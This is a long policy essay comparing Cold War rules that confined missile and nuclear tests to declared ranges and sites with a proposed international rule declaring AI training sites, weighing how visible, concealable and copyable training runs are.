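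The rules had to allow some movement. A deployed mobile launcher could visit a range, and its owner could either keep counting it as deployed, in which case it could stay for at most 45 days, or count it as a test launcher. Test launchers on trains could leave a range, since a missile designed to travel by rail has to be tested on a railway. Each train had to return to the same range within 30 days, and only one train, with at most three launchers, could be out at a time. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* required at least 24 hours' notice to the other side before each departure.

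A missile under development also had its own status as a prototype, as long as its owner had flight-tested no more than twenty and deployed no launchers for it, and no warheads were attributed to it. Prototypes could not be kept at submarine bases or at the maintenance facilities of land bases, where their presence might have looked like covert deployment.

### Missiles that launch satellites

A missile that carries a warhead can also carry a satellite. Both governments wanted to use surplus missiles this way, and the US commentary accepts that this was a valid and economical use, but a rocket waiting to launch a satellite could still be used as a weapon.

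START I allowed each side five space-launch facilities with a total of 20 missile launchers, of which no more than ten could be silos or mobile launchers. A 2001 amendment raised the combined limit on silos and mobile launchers to twelve, of which at most ten could be mobile (University of Oslo, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*). A facility could not hold more missiles than launchers, so it could not keep spares. It also could not overlap a missile base, and the 100-kilometre rule applied to it as well.

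Rockets launched from space-launch facilities were not allowed to carry re-entry vehicles, which protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, because such a launch would have been a weapons test at a site not meant for one. Inspectors had no right to visit these facilities, so each side checked compliance using satellites, declarations and what it could observe of the other's flights.

### Notice of launches

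SALT II would have required each side to give advance notice of planned launches of intercontinental missiles, with one large exception. A side could launch a single missile from a test range or a deployment area without notice if it did not plan for the missile to fly beyond its own territory. This did not apply if two or more missiles were to be in the air at once. The exception favoured the Soviet Union, which could fire from Tyuratam and land the missile on Kamchatka, while an American missile fired from California towards Kwajalein had to cross the Pacific.

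The two governments dropped that distinction in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching land-based or submarine-launched strategic missiles. START I then required notice of every flight test, including launches that put objects into space (Russian Life, 2009).

Britain tested its submarine missiles with American help, which raised the question of how START applied to a third country's missiles. In July 1990 the chief US negotiator told the Soviets that the United States would treat any missile launched from its soil as its own, but that launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he also said that START would not regulate American radio and radar support for those launches, even when the equipment was at a US test range.

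### Telemetry

Each side wanted the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers, because flight tests helped determine how the treaties counted deployed missiles. Under START I, for example, a new type of missile counted as carrying at least as many warheads as the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any of its tests. Each manoeuvre to release a re-entry vehicle counted even if the missile released nothing, so a missile that released six re-entry vehicles and made the manoeuvres for two more counted as tested with eight.

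Telemetry can also help analysts to estimate how much a missile can carry. Suppose that its last stage has a thrust of 100,000 newtons and that an instrument on board records an acceleration of 25 metres per second squared just before the engine stops:

100,000 newtons ÷ 25 metres per second squared = 4,000 kilograms

If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kilograms of a total mass of about 4,000, the missile is carrying about 3,000. Such estimates were necessary under START I because the treaty limited each side's deployed missiles to a total throw-weight (roughly the load they could deliver) of 3,600 tonnes.

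SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The testing side therefore had to judge which measurements its rival needed, and the rival could not easily prove that an encrypted signal contained them.

START I replaced this judgement with a general duty to broadcast. Each side still decided what to measure during a flight test, but it had to transmit all the measurements made on board, and it could not encrypt them, jam them, send them in a narrow beam or store them in a capsule for later recovery. After the test it also had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them.

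Each side could keep some test data secret by encrypting or storing the measurements from up to eleven flight tests a year, and a test in which it did both counted as two. No more than four of these tests could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a separate mechanism for aiming several warheads. The negotiators had replaced the question of whether a particular use of encryption impeded verification with a limit that both sides could count.

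### Inspectors at the ranges

The SALT agreements relied on national technical means of verification. START I kept these and added a detailed data exchange, in which each side listed its test ranges, gave their coordinates and supplied scale diagrams. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex J Other Requirements* specifies that the diagrams had to show every test silo, including any outside the range's marked boundary. The United States had one range, Vandenberg, with ten launchers. The Soviet ranges included Nenoksa, on the White Sea, where the navy tested submarine-launched missiles.

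The parties updated all the data every six months and reported most changes within five days. A side that set up a new range had to announce it at least 30 days before missiles or mobile launchers appeared there. The 1978 rules for ABM ranges had allowed notice up to 30 days after construction began. START I also banned concealment at test ranges, including any attempt to hide which missile belonged to which launcher. It allowed cover at missile bases and in deployment areas, so the ranges had to be more open to satellites than the bases were.

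Inspectors could check the declarations in person. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, each side could carry out up to fifteen data update inspections a year, which covered test ranges and many other facilities. A U.S. Department of Defense document refers to the next such inspection at Nenoksa. The parties also negotiated a separate agreement on inspecting the ranges' soft-site launchers, which stand above ground instead of in silos and can fire several types of missile.

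Silos used for training crews could look operational, and according to the US commentary, even very intrusive inspection could not establish whether a particular training silo could launch a missile. START I therefore barred the parties from putting real missiles in training silos, rather than requiring the silos to be incapable of launching. It allowed only inert models, which had to differ visibly from real missiles.

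### New START

New START dropped the separate cap on test launchers and counted them towards the overall limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, so a state that wanted more of them had room for fewer other launchers and bombers. Article IV still confined test launchers to test ranges. Other non-deployed launchers could be at bases, training facilities, space-launch facilities, and places where the parties built, loaded, stored, repaired or eliminated them.

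New START no longer limited how many missiles a side could keep at its test ranges, or how many spares it could have in total. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* objects that a state could own unlimited reloads, that the warhead limit would not apply to any warheads on them, and that the definitions of a deployed missile and a non-deployed launcher depend on each other.

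The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the treaty's verification system as less costly and complex than START I's, although it kept the shared database, notifications and inspections. Inspectors could still visit test ranges, but these visits shared a quota of eight inspections a year with visits to other sites without deployed weapons. The two sides stopped all inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

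The exchange of telemetry shrank the most under New START. Each party shared recordings from the same number of its launches, at most five a year, and chose which launches to share. The parties needed the data less than before because New START did not limit throw-weight and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check at the base. The parties continued to notify each other of launches under the 1988 agreement, and when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending those notices.

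| Treaty | What was allowed at ranges | Numerical cap | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for testing and training | No significant increase, with no figure | National technical means |
| SALT II | Launchers for testing and training, at four named ranges and any others notified | Any increase below 15 per cent | National technical means, limits on encryption, notice of some launches |
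| START I | Test launchers, missiles for testing, visiting mobile launchers | 45 test launchers, later 40; 35 missiles, later 25 | National technical means, data exchange, notice of all flight tests, telemetry from most tests, inspections |
| New START | Test launchers and other non-deployed launchers and missiles | No separate cap; test launchers counted within the 800 | National technical means, data exchange, notice of launches, telemetry from up to five launches a year, inspections |

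## Disputes over what happened at and beyond the ranges

The rules on test ranges gave little guidance on equipment that a party removed from a range. In March 1987, US intelligence saw the main parts of a Soviet ABM radar at an electronics plant in Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, about 550 kilometres southwest of Moscow. Gomel was neither a test range nor a deployment area.

### Two radars at Gomel

The parts at Gomel belonged to a Flat Twin, the type of radar that had appeared on Kamchatka in 1975. A van for a smaller ABM radar, the Pawn Shop, stood nearby. Both had apparently come from Sary Shagan, where Soviet crews were taking ABM radars apart by January 1987. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) told Congress on 2 December that the Soviet Union had violated the ABM Treaty by "initiating deployment" of the radars at Gomel. He conceded that the Soviets were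 probably not building a missile defence there, but held that deploying such radars at Gomel for any function was inconsistent with the treaty.

The Soviet Union replied that nobody had reassembled the Flat Twin, that the Pawn Shop van held no radar equipment, and that the parts were for civilian use. It invited American inspectors to Gomel and to a site near Moscow with a second Pawn Shop container, although the treaty did not require it to. Soviet leaders were less open among themselves. In a memo of 21 November, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) dismissed American charges about mobile ABM radars as biased and did not mention Gomel. It advised leaving such matters to the Standing Consultative Commission and keeping them out of the coming summit.

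The inspectors finished their visit on 23 December, three weeks after Reagan announced his verdict. A State Department spokeswoman said they "took a lot of pictures", but the department withheld judgment, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. The team reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviets had said, but Washington kept to its charge because substantial parts of the radars were still at the site.

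The treaty did not define "deployment". Sidney Graybeal, the former US commissioner, thought the Flat Twin parts were no more a violation than a radar that the United States had returned from its own range to the manufacturer and left there in pieces. His argument is persuasive as long as the parts stay disassembled. But a crew could assemble a Flat Twin in months instead of years, so the Americans had some reason to want the parts gone.

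The US instructions for the 1988 review of the treaty, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, called for the verifiable destruction of every part, including the Flat Twin's pedestal support base. That October the Soviet Union offered to destroy the parts, while still denying a violation. It did so over the winter. In 1990 the first Bush administration accepted that the violation had ended, but complained that the Soviets had not followed some of the agreed procedures.

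Soviet negotiators had also proposed general procedures for dismantling radars at ranges to prevent the problem from recurring. A rule on declared training sites would need similar procedures for chips, because data-centre owners replace them regularly and can sell the old ones.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Engineers can also use what they learn at a range to build a later weapon, and the treaty did not forbid that. The US Army set up the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977 to find out whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead simply by hitting it. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), by the Army's missile-defence historians in *The Eagle*, describes how the interceptor opened a four-metre net of spokes just before impact to catch its target.

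The first three attempts failed. In the fourth, in June 1984, a target missile took off from Vandenberg in California, and about twenty minutes later the Army launched the interceptor from Meck Island, in Kwajalein Atoll. The two collided high above the Pacific at a combined speed of more than six kilometres per second.

Article IV allowed the test because the launcher was fixed, on land and at an agreed test range. The Soviet Union objected under Article VI that the United States was giving its Minuteman missiles the ability to intercept other missiles. The Americans answered that they had used only two of the Minuteman's three stages and that the result looked different from an operational missile. This was a reasonable answer, though Washington would probably not have accepted it if the Soviets had converted one of their own intercontinental missiles.

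GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to mislead the Soviet Union about American missile defences. The department dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it. GAO concluded that the 1984 collision was genuine, although the Army had made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensor to find. A rival watching a known range may therefore see a test staged to mislead it.

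The Army judged the interceptor too heavy and too expensive to deploy, according to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*. But it led to a lighter design that hit its target in a test from Kwajalein in January 1991, and CSIS counts both designs among the forerunners of the interceptors that now defend the United States. Lawful tests at a range thus helped produce a national missile defence of the kind the treaty banned. The work took about twenty years, and the United States left the treaty before deploying the system.

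### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a nationwide missile defence. Its planners wanted to test lasers, sensors and interceptors in space as well as on the ground, despite the ban in Article V.

In October 1985 the administration adopted a looser reading of that ban, like the one the Heritage Foundation put forward the same year. This "broad" reading placed technologies newer than 1972 only under Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty. The statement restricted the deployment of systems "based on other physical principles" but did not mention testing. The traditional "narrow" reading applied Article V's ban to every technology.

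Under the broad reading, tests would no longer have been confined to ranges. A state could have built any number of lasers or particle-beam weapons for testing and used them anywhere, while the cap of fifteen launchers still applied to the older equipment.

Holmes and Weinrod (1987) of the Heritage Foundation argued in *Weighing the Evidence* that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of new technologies. They asked why the negotiators would have written a separate statement on these technologies if Article V already covered them. Five provisions, including Agreed Statement D, restricted only deployment, while others also restricted development and testing, so the drafters evidently knew how to write the wider ban. Holmes and Weinrod also cited a 1972 letter to Congress in which Secretary of State William Rogers wrote that the treaty would not permit the "deployment" of an ABM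 system without interceptors, launchers and radars, but did not mention tests.

Supporters of the narrow reading argued that Agreed Statement D was not redundant. It begins by referring to Article III, which concerns fixed land-based systems. The treaty allowed both sides to develop and test new technologies at fixed sites, so the negotiators needed to make clear that neither could deploy them without further agreement.

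The case for the narrow reading is much stronger, and the negotiating record adds to it. In September 1971, Graybeal asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. That December, the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff proposed defining an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, because both sides recognised that there could be other systems in future. The Soviet negotiators accepted the wording but said that some of their own delegation had strongly objected. Paul Nitze was the only American negotiator who later supported the broad reading.

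The two camps also disagreed about how much the narrow reading hindered research. Holmes and Weinrod complained that it prevented realistic tests of space-based interceptors and of aircraft carrying infrared sensors. The physicist Ashton Carter, after a classified study for the Reagan administration, concluded that researchers could address all the technical questions about feasibility without violating the narrow reading. The administration never applied the broad reading, and the Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993.

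Planners also found ways to learn about space weapons without testing them in orbit. By 1990 they intended to test Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors meant to wait in orbit, by launching them on rockets from Kwajalein. The interceptors would fall back to Earth without entering orbit, so the tests would not count as space-based. To avoid testing a complete prototype, the planners would leave off each interceptor's main engine. The ground launches were probably legal under the ABM Treaty, but it was doubtful whether the treaty allowed the sensors, which could guide an interceptor without an ABM radar. Confining tests to a range would have done little to slow this programme, because its engineers could get most of the data they needed there.

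A later dispute also concerned what engineers could learn from permitted tests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it let a party test cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown its 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 from a mobile one. He said Russia had combined the two kinds of test to develop a banned mobile missile. Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly more than 500 kilometres, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

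### Five silos at Fort Greely

In 2001 the Pentagon's Ballistic Missile Defense Organization proposed a "test bed" in Alaska, with five interceptor silos at Fort Greely and two on Kodiak Island. The 1978 rules let the United States declare a new range there, and the seven silos were less than half the number of test launchers the treaty allowed. But a new range also had to be consistent with the treaty's objectives, and the organisation said the test bed could also serve as an emergency defence against a few missiles from northeast Asia.

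In *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, Gronlund and Wright found that the planned Fort Greely silos would be useless for flight tests. The missiles would have had to fly over land, which safety rules did not allow, and a Pentagon official told the Senate that there were no plans to launch any from Fort Greely during testing. The official said that building there would still let engineers study how fuel aged in the Arctic, rehearse maintenance, and prove the layout of a field from which several interceptors could be fired at once. Gronlund and Wright replied that studying fuel did not require five silos, and that engineers could not prove the layout for salvos without firing a salvo.

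The other equipment also looked more suitable for defence than for testing. The plan included upgrading the radar on Shemya Island, which the Soviet Union had complained about in 1975. The radar faced Russia and could not cover the Pacific test area, but it could detect missiles flying from North Korea towards much of the United States. Fort Greely was also to have two terminals for communicating with interceptors in flight. A working defence needs a spare terminal, whereas a test crew can postpone the launch if its only one fails. Gronlund and Wright still expected the emergency defence to fail in a real attack, because the interceptors were immature and Alaska had no ABM radar.

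Officials were open about the second purpose. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the organisation, told senators that he did not expect it to be difficult to make Fort Greely operational, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Team Unveils Missile Defense Plans; Democrats Upset*. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, asked whether a test site "becomes illegal if you harbor the intention" of making it operational, and said the answer would take a great deal of legal argument. Representative John Spratt, a Democrat, called the plan a "terribly thin deployment" and probably a treaty violation, according to International Information Programs, a State Department service. Spring (2001), who wanted the United States to leave the ABM Treaty, also wrote in *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* that the treaty prohibited interceptors in Alaska.

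Construction at Fort Greely helped set the date of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A contractor began clearing trees on 28 August 2001, and the Pentagon planned to start on the silos the following spring. Withdrawal required six months' notice, so Gronlund and Wright calculated that the government would have to give it that autumn or winter. Bush gave notice on 13 December, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Builders broke ground a few days later at Delta Junction, the town beside the fort, according to Atomic Archive.

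The administration had reasons to leave the treaty besides the silos. Wolfowitz had named two other likely conflicts with it: tracking a long-range target with a ship's radar, and using ABM and other radars together in a test. International Information Programs' *Wolfowitz Urges Support of Congress for Missile Defense* (2001) records that he also told senators the treaty's "very purpose" was to prohibit the defences the administration wanted. The administration did not start on the silos while the treaty was in force, even though it had a legal argument ready for calling them a test site.

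### Breakout or containment

Critics of the treaty argued that the Soviet Union was using permitted work to prepare a breakout. Reagan argued that Soviet activities, including new radars, quick reloading of launchers, movable components and activity at Gomel, together suggested that Moscow "may be preparing" a national defence. He also said the Soviets had operated air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time so often that they had probably tested air-defence components in an ABM mode. But he acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient for a full assessment.

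The defenders could point out that no Soviet national defence ever appeared. American observers saw only three Flat Twin and three Pawn Shop radars at the ranges, and the Soviet Union did not add either type to the defences around Moscow. In 1988 the office running Reagan's own missile-defence programme estimated that, even if the treaty ended at once, the Soviets could not finish a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors until after 2000. Wolfowitz, then a Pentagon under-secretary, told Congress in 1989 that a breakout was unlikely for at least five years.

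The clearest Soviet violation of the treaty was a large early-warning radar far from any test range. US intelligence found it under construction in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. By November 1987 Zaikov and colleagues were suggesting, as a last resort, that Moscow offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. In 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the whole radar without conditions and admitted the violation.

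The defenders have the stronger argument about equipment. The Americans spotted the radars at Gomel and Krasnoyarsk before either could work as part of a missile defence, and the Soviets eventually gave them up under diplomatic pressure. But these radars were large enough for satellites to photograph, and the record cannot show how many smaller violations went unnoticed. The critics were right that tests at a range can prepare the way for a national defence. The United States later built one, but it first gave six months' notice and left the treaty to do so.

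## Does a training run resemble a missile test?

Confining tests to known ranges helped to restrain missile forces because of what missiles are and how states bring them into service. The same arrangement would suit AI training if four premises held:

1. Nobody can build the dangerous capability without this activity.
2. The activity needs a special place.
3. Other states can see it from outside.
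4. Its product cannot spread without further production that other states can also see.

All four were roughly true of long-range missiles. Training runs meet the first three only in part, and they fail the last.

### Whether a dangerous model needs a large run

Training an AI model is closer to manufacturing a missile than to testing one. A state needs flight tests to be confident that a missile will work, but it can field the missile without them. It cannot field a model without training it, because an untrained model's parameters are random numbers. In this respect, the case for controlling training is stronger than the case for controlling flight tests.

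The most capable models also need a great deal of training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a long halt to developing AI that far exceeds human ability. They think states could verify the halt because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

But the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take far less in four years:

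10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single advance, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training, whereas the ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory work.

Some gains in AI capability need no new training run, because a model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before it answers. Missile engineers found no comparable way to avoid flight tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers training computation defensible to monitor in the near term, but not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

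### Whether it needs a special place

A long-range missile test needs thousands of kilometres of land or ocean under the flight path, and instruments where the missile comes down. A training run needs chips, a fast interconnect, electricity and cooling. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that finishes in 30 days, with chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the requirement is about 98,000 H100s. Each draws around 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers and cooling is included:

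98,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 137 megawatts

That is about as much electricity as 110,000 American homes use, and few buildings need that much. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban new training, needs only about 1,000 H100s for the same month. These would draw 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary commercial data centres can supply. At the proposal's price of $500,000 for sixteen chips, they would cost about $30 million. A stricter threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but it also means that a covered run could happen in many more places.

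A large data centre also has more uses than a missile range. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its owner can also rent it to others. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The Soviet Union could not have used the American missile range at Vandenberg unnoticed. A list of training sites would therefore need some record of who was using them.

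### Whether others can see it

Unlike a missile test, a training run has no flight for satellites and radars to track. From outside, a rival can see a building drawing power and giving off heat, but the building would also do this during other heavy computing.

Opinions differ on how easily a training run can be hidden. Daley calls a large run a "reasonably visible industrial event", since it takes chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which argues that the world should have the option of a verified pause, describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks that even this understates the difficulty of controlling AI, because Anthropic does not mention China.

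Daley's description is more accurate for the site, and Anthropic's is more accurate for the activity. A satellite can find a building that uses 137 megawatts, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Missiles were once hard to classify too. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, largely because the two now looked different. Data-centre builders might one day make training and inference sites as easy to tell apart, but their customers have little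 reason to ask for that now.

A rival would also have less time to respond to a training run. After observing a missile test, it usually had years before the missile entered service in large numbers. With AI, it would have only until the run ended, and a developer with twice as many chips could finish in about half the time. Daley argues that detecting a prohibited run only after someone has copied the model gives monitors information but no warning.

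### Whether the product can spread unseen

A flight test uses up the missile. To deploy a hundred more, a state needs factories, trained crews and silos or vehicles, and satellites can photograph much of that work. Missile defences took even longer to build.

A trained model needs no factory. If it has 100 billion parameters and stores each in two bytes, it takes up 200 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can send it to another data centre in less than three minutes:

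200 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 160 seconds

A model can spread quickly once its parameters are published. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei added R1 to their services within days to weeks, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A developer that kept its parameters secret could still copy the model across its own data centres just as fast, and a thief could copy the parameters too.

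Copies still need chips to run on, so a state with few chips cannot use a model on a large scale. But a state with many inference sites can replace an old model with a new one on the same machines, as if a country could send new missiles over a telephone line to all the silos it had already built.

### Why the limits are the other way round

The missile treaties mainly limited deployed weapons, whereas a declared-site rule would limit the creation of models, because models can be copied once they exist. A state that failed to detect a missile test could still respond when new silos appeared, but a state that failed to detect a training run might see nothing more until its rival used the model. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must halt training before anyone produces a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also need more invasive measures to control inference.

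A single violation would be much more serious for AI training than it was for missile testing. A few extra missiles or ABM launchers at a test range would have changed little, but one hidden training run might produce the entire capability that an agreement was meant to prevent. Verification would therefore have to be better than it was for missiles, even though training is harder to observe.

Declared training sites would also differ from agreed test ranges in that the ranges were a small exception to a limit on deployment, whereas the sites would contain all of a country's largest AI projects. Listing the sites would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model at one of them. Unless the agreement also capped training runs, its main benefit would be notice of what the other side was doing. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because both sides could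 continue development with less fear of surprise.

Governments may also restrict finished models. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A declared-site rule would not have removed that concern, since the models already existed.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

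The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer parallel because it limited the development of new nuclear warheads but not the number a state could deploy. It also confined testing to specified places.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed a failure to ban nuclear testing altogether. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley observes that the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty, signed later that year, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. By the mid-1970s the United States had spent more than $300 million in a decade trying to tell explosions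 from earthquakes, and still thought a complete ban would need some inspections.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. Negotiators drafted the treaty in about three weeks, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant's memoir. They had the text printed on treaty paper with a blank for the threshold, which they left to the two leaders. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July with a limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. AI negotiators could similarly agree on how to count and check training runs before their leaders chose the limit.

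*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the US government's explanation of the agreement, includes the verification protocol, which required each side to give the boundaries of its test sites and describe the rock beneath them, including its density, porosity and water content. Each side had to report the location of each test afterward. For every geologically distinct testing area, it also had to disclose the yields of two past or future tests, each between 15 and 150 kilotons and as near the upper limit as possible.

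The rock mattered because the same explosion produces a stronger seismic signal in some places than in others. Seismologists use a relation of this form:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends heavily on the local geology. If *b* is 0.75 and analysts are wrong about *a* by 0.3, their yield estimate will be wrong by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5. They could mistake a lawful 150-kiloton test for a 375-kiloton one, or the reverse. Two tests of known and different yields in the same area give them two equations for estimating *a* and *b*.

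A state that tried to estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use would face a similar difficulty, because the estimate depends on the chips, the cooling and the efficiency of the software. Developers could help the state calibrate its estimates by disclosing the true size of a few runs at each site. The missile treaties include no equally simple way to calibrate a rival's sensors.

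### Peaceful explosions

Engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large construction projects, and the Soviet Union had an active programme. According to the American explanation, there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear device and that of a weapon. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location. Any underground nuclear explosion at a specified test site counted as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, and any underground nuclear explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. In 1976 a companion treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion, so that neither side could test a larger weapon by presenting it as a peaceful explosion.

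An AI agreement could also classify computing by place, treating all work at declared training sites as training. It would then need a separate limit on what inference sites could do. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model at an inference site and call the work inference.

The companion treaty allowed engineers to set off a group of charges almost at once, totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no single charge exceeded 150. Distant seismometers could measure only the total, so for any group above 150 kilotons the other side could send observers and lower instruments into the hole beside each charge. The Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its territory under an arms control agreement. Like those seismometers, an electricity meter at a data centre measures only the total, so it cannot distinguish one large training run from a hundred small ones.

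Neither side ratified the two treaties for many years, but in 1976 each said it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaties entered into force in December 1990, after the governments agreed on stronger verification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The new rules provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

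The two sides also allowed for error, because designers could not predict yields exactly. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes an understanding that permitted one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. AI developers would need this allowance less, because they can usually calculate a run's FLOP in advance and stop when they reach the limit.

Training runs are also harder to limit because a developer can pause training, save the parameters and continue later at another site. The computation adds up, so an AI agreement would have to count all the computation used to train a model. Nuclear tests do not add up in this way, since two 100-kiloton explosions do not prove that a 200-kiloton warhead works. The test ban also had the advantage that a state still had to manufacture each new warhead after testing the design.

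### One small plant for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention confines production more tightly. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. A state may keep up to one tonne of them in total at any one time, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* normally requires a state to make these chemicals at a single small-scale facility.

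The annex restricts the equipment as well as the output. No reaction vessel at the facility may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. An inspector can therefore check whether a plant is suitable for mass production without judging its owner's intentions. The state must describe a new facility to the convention's Technical Secretariat at least 180 days before it opens, declare its production every year, and accept inspections and monitoring instruments.

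The convention makes exceptions for smaller quantities. A second facility may produce up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may each produce that amount for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. An AI agreement could likewise set several thresholds and limit the equipment at sites where large-scale training is not allowed.

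The comparison is weaker once production ends. A stockpile of sarin grows only when somebody makes more, so a limit on its size has a clear meaning. A model has no comparable quantity, and a limit on the number of copies would be very hard to check. Schedule 1 chemicals also have few peaceful uses, so a state loses little by confining them to one plant. AI companies would lose much more if they had to confine training in the same way.

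### The case for using the missile precedent anyway

A training run is not much like a missile flight, but the missile treaties show how two hostile governments made a complicated boundary workable. The governments identified sites, capped what each side could keep there, defined what counted as a test, and met privately when that definition proved inadequate. An AI agreement would need all of these measures.

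Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that simple, complete bans have usually lasted better in wartime than rules with exceptions. They cite the US-Soviet arms control agreements as evidence that complicated rules can sometimes work, but note that these agreements bound only two countries and applied to weapons in peacetime. An agreement between the United States and China could start with the same advantages, though other countries with many chips would eventually have to join. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest restricting computing hardware as one way to verify limits on military AI.

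The forum may be the most useful part to copy, because it does not depend on how visible training is. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI fits poorly into treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor. They also think AI developers, governments and security experts lack a standing forum to compare what they know before a crisis. They helped organise a conference of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026 and plan another for April 2027. A conference cannot settle complaints between governments as the Standing Consultative Commission did, but it could work on definitions before diplomats need them.

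### The case against

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access.

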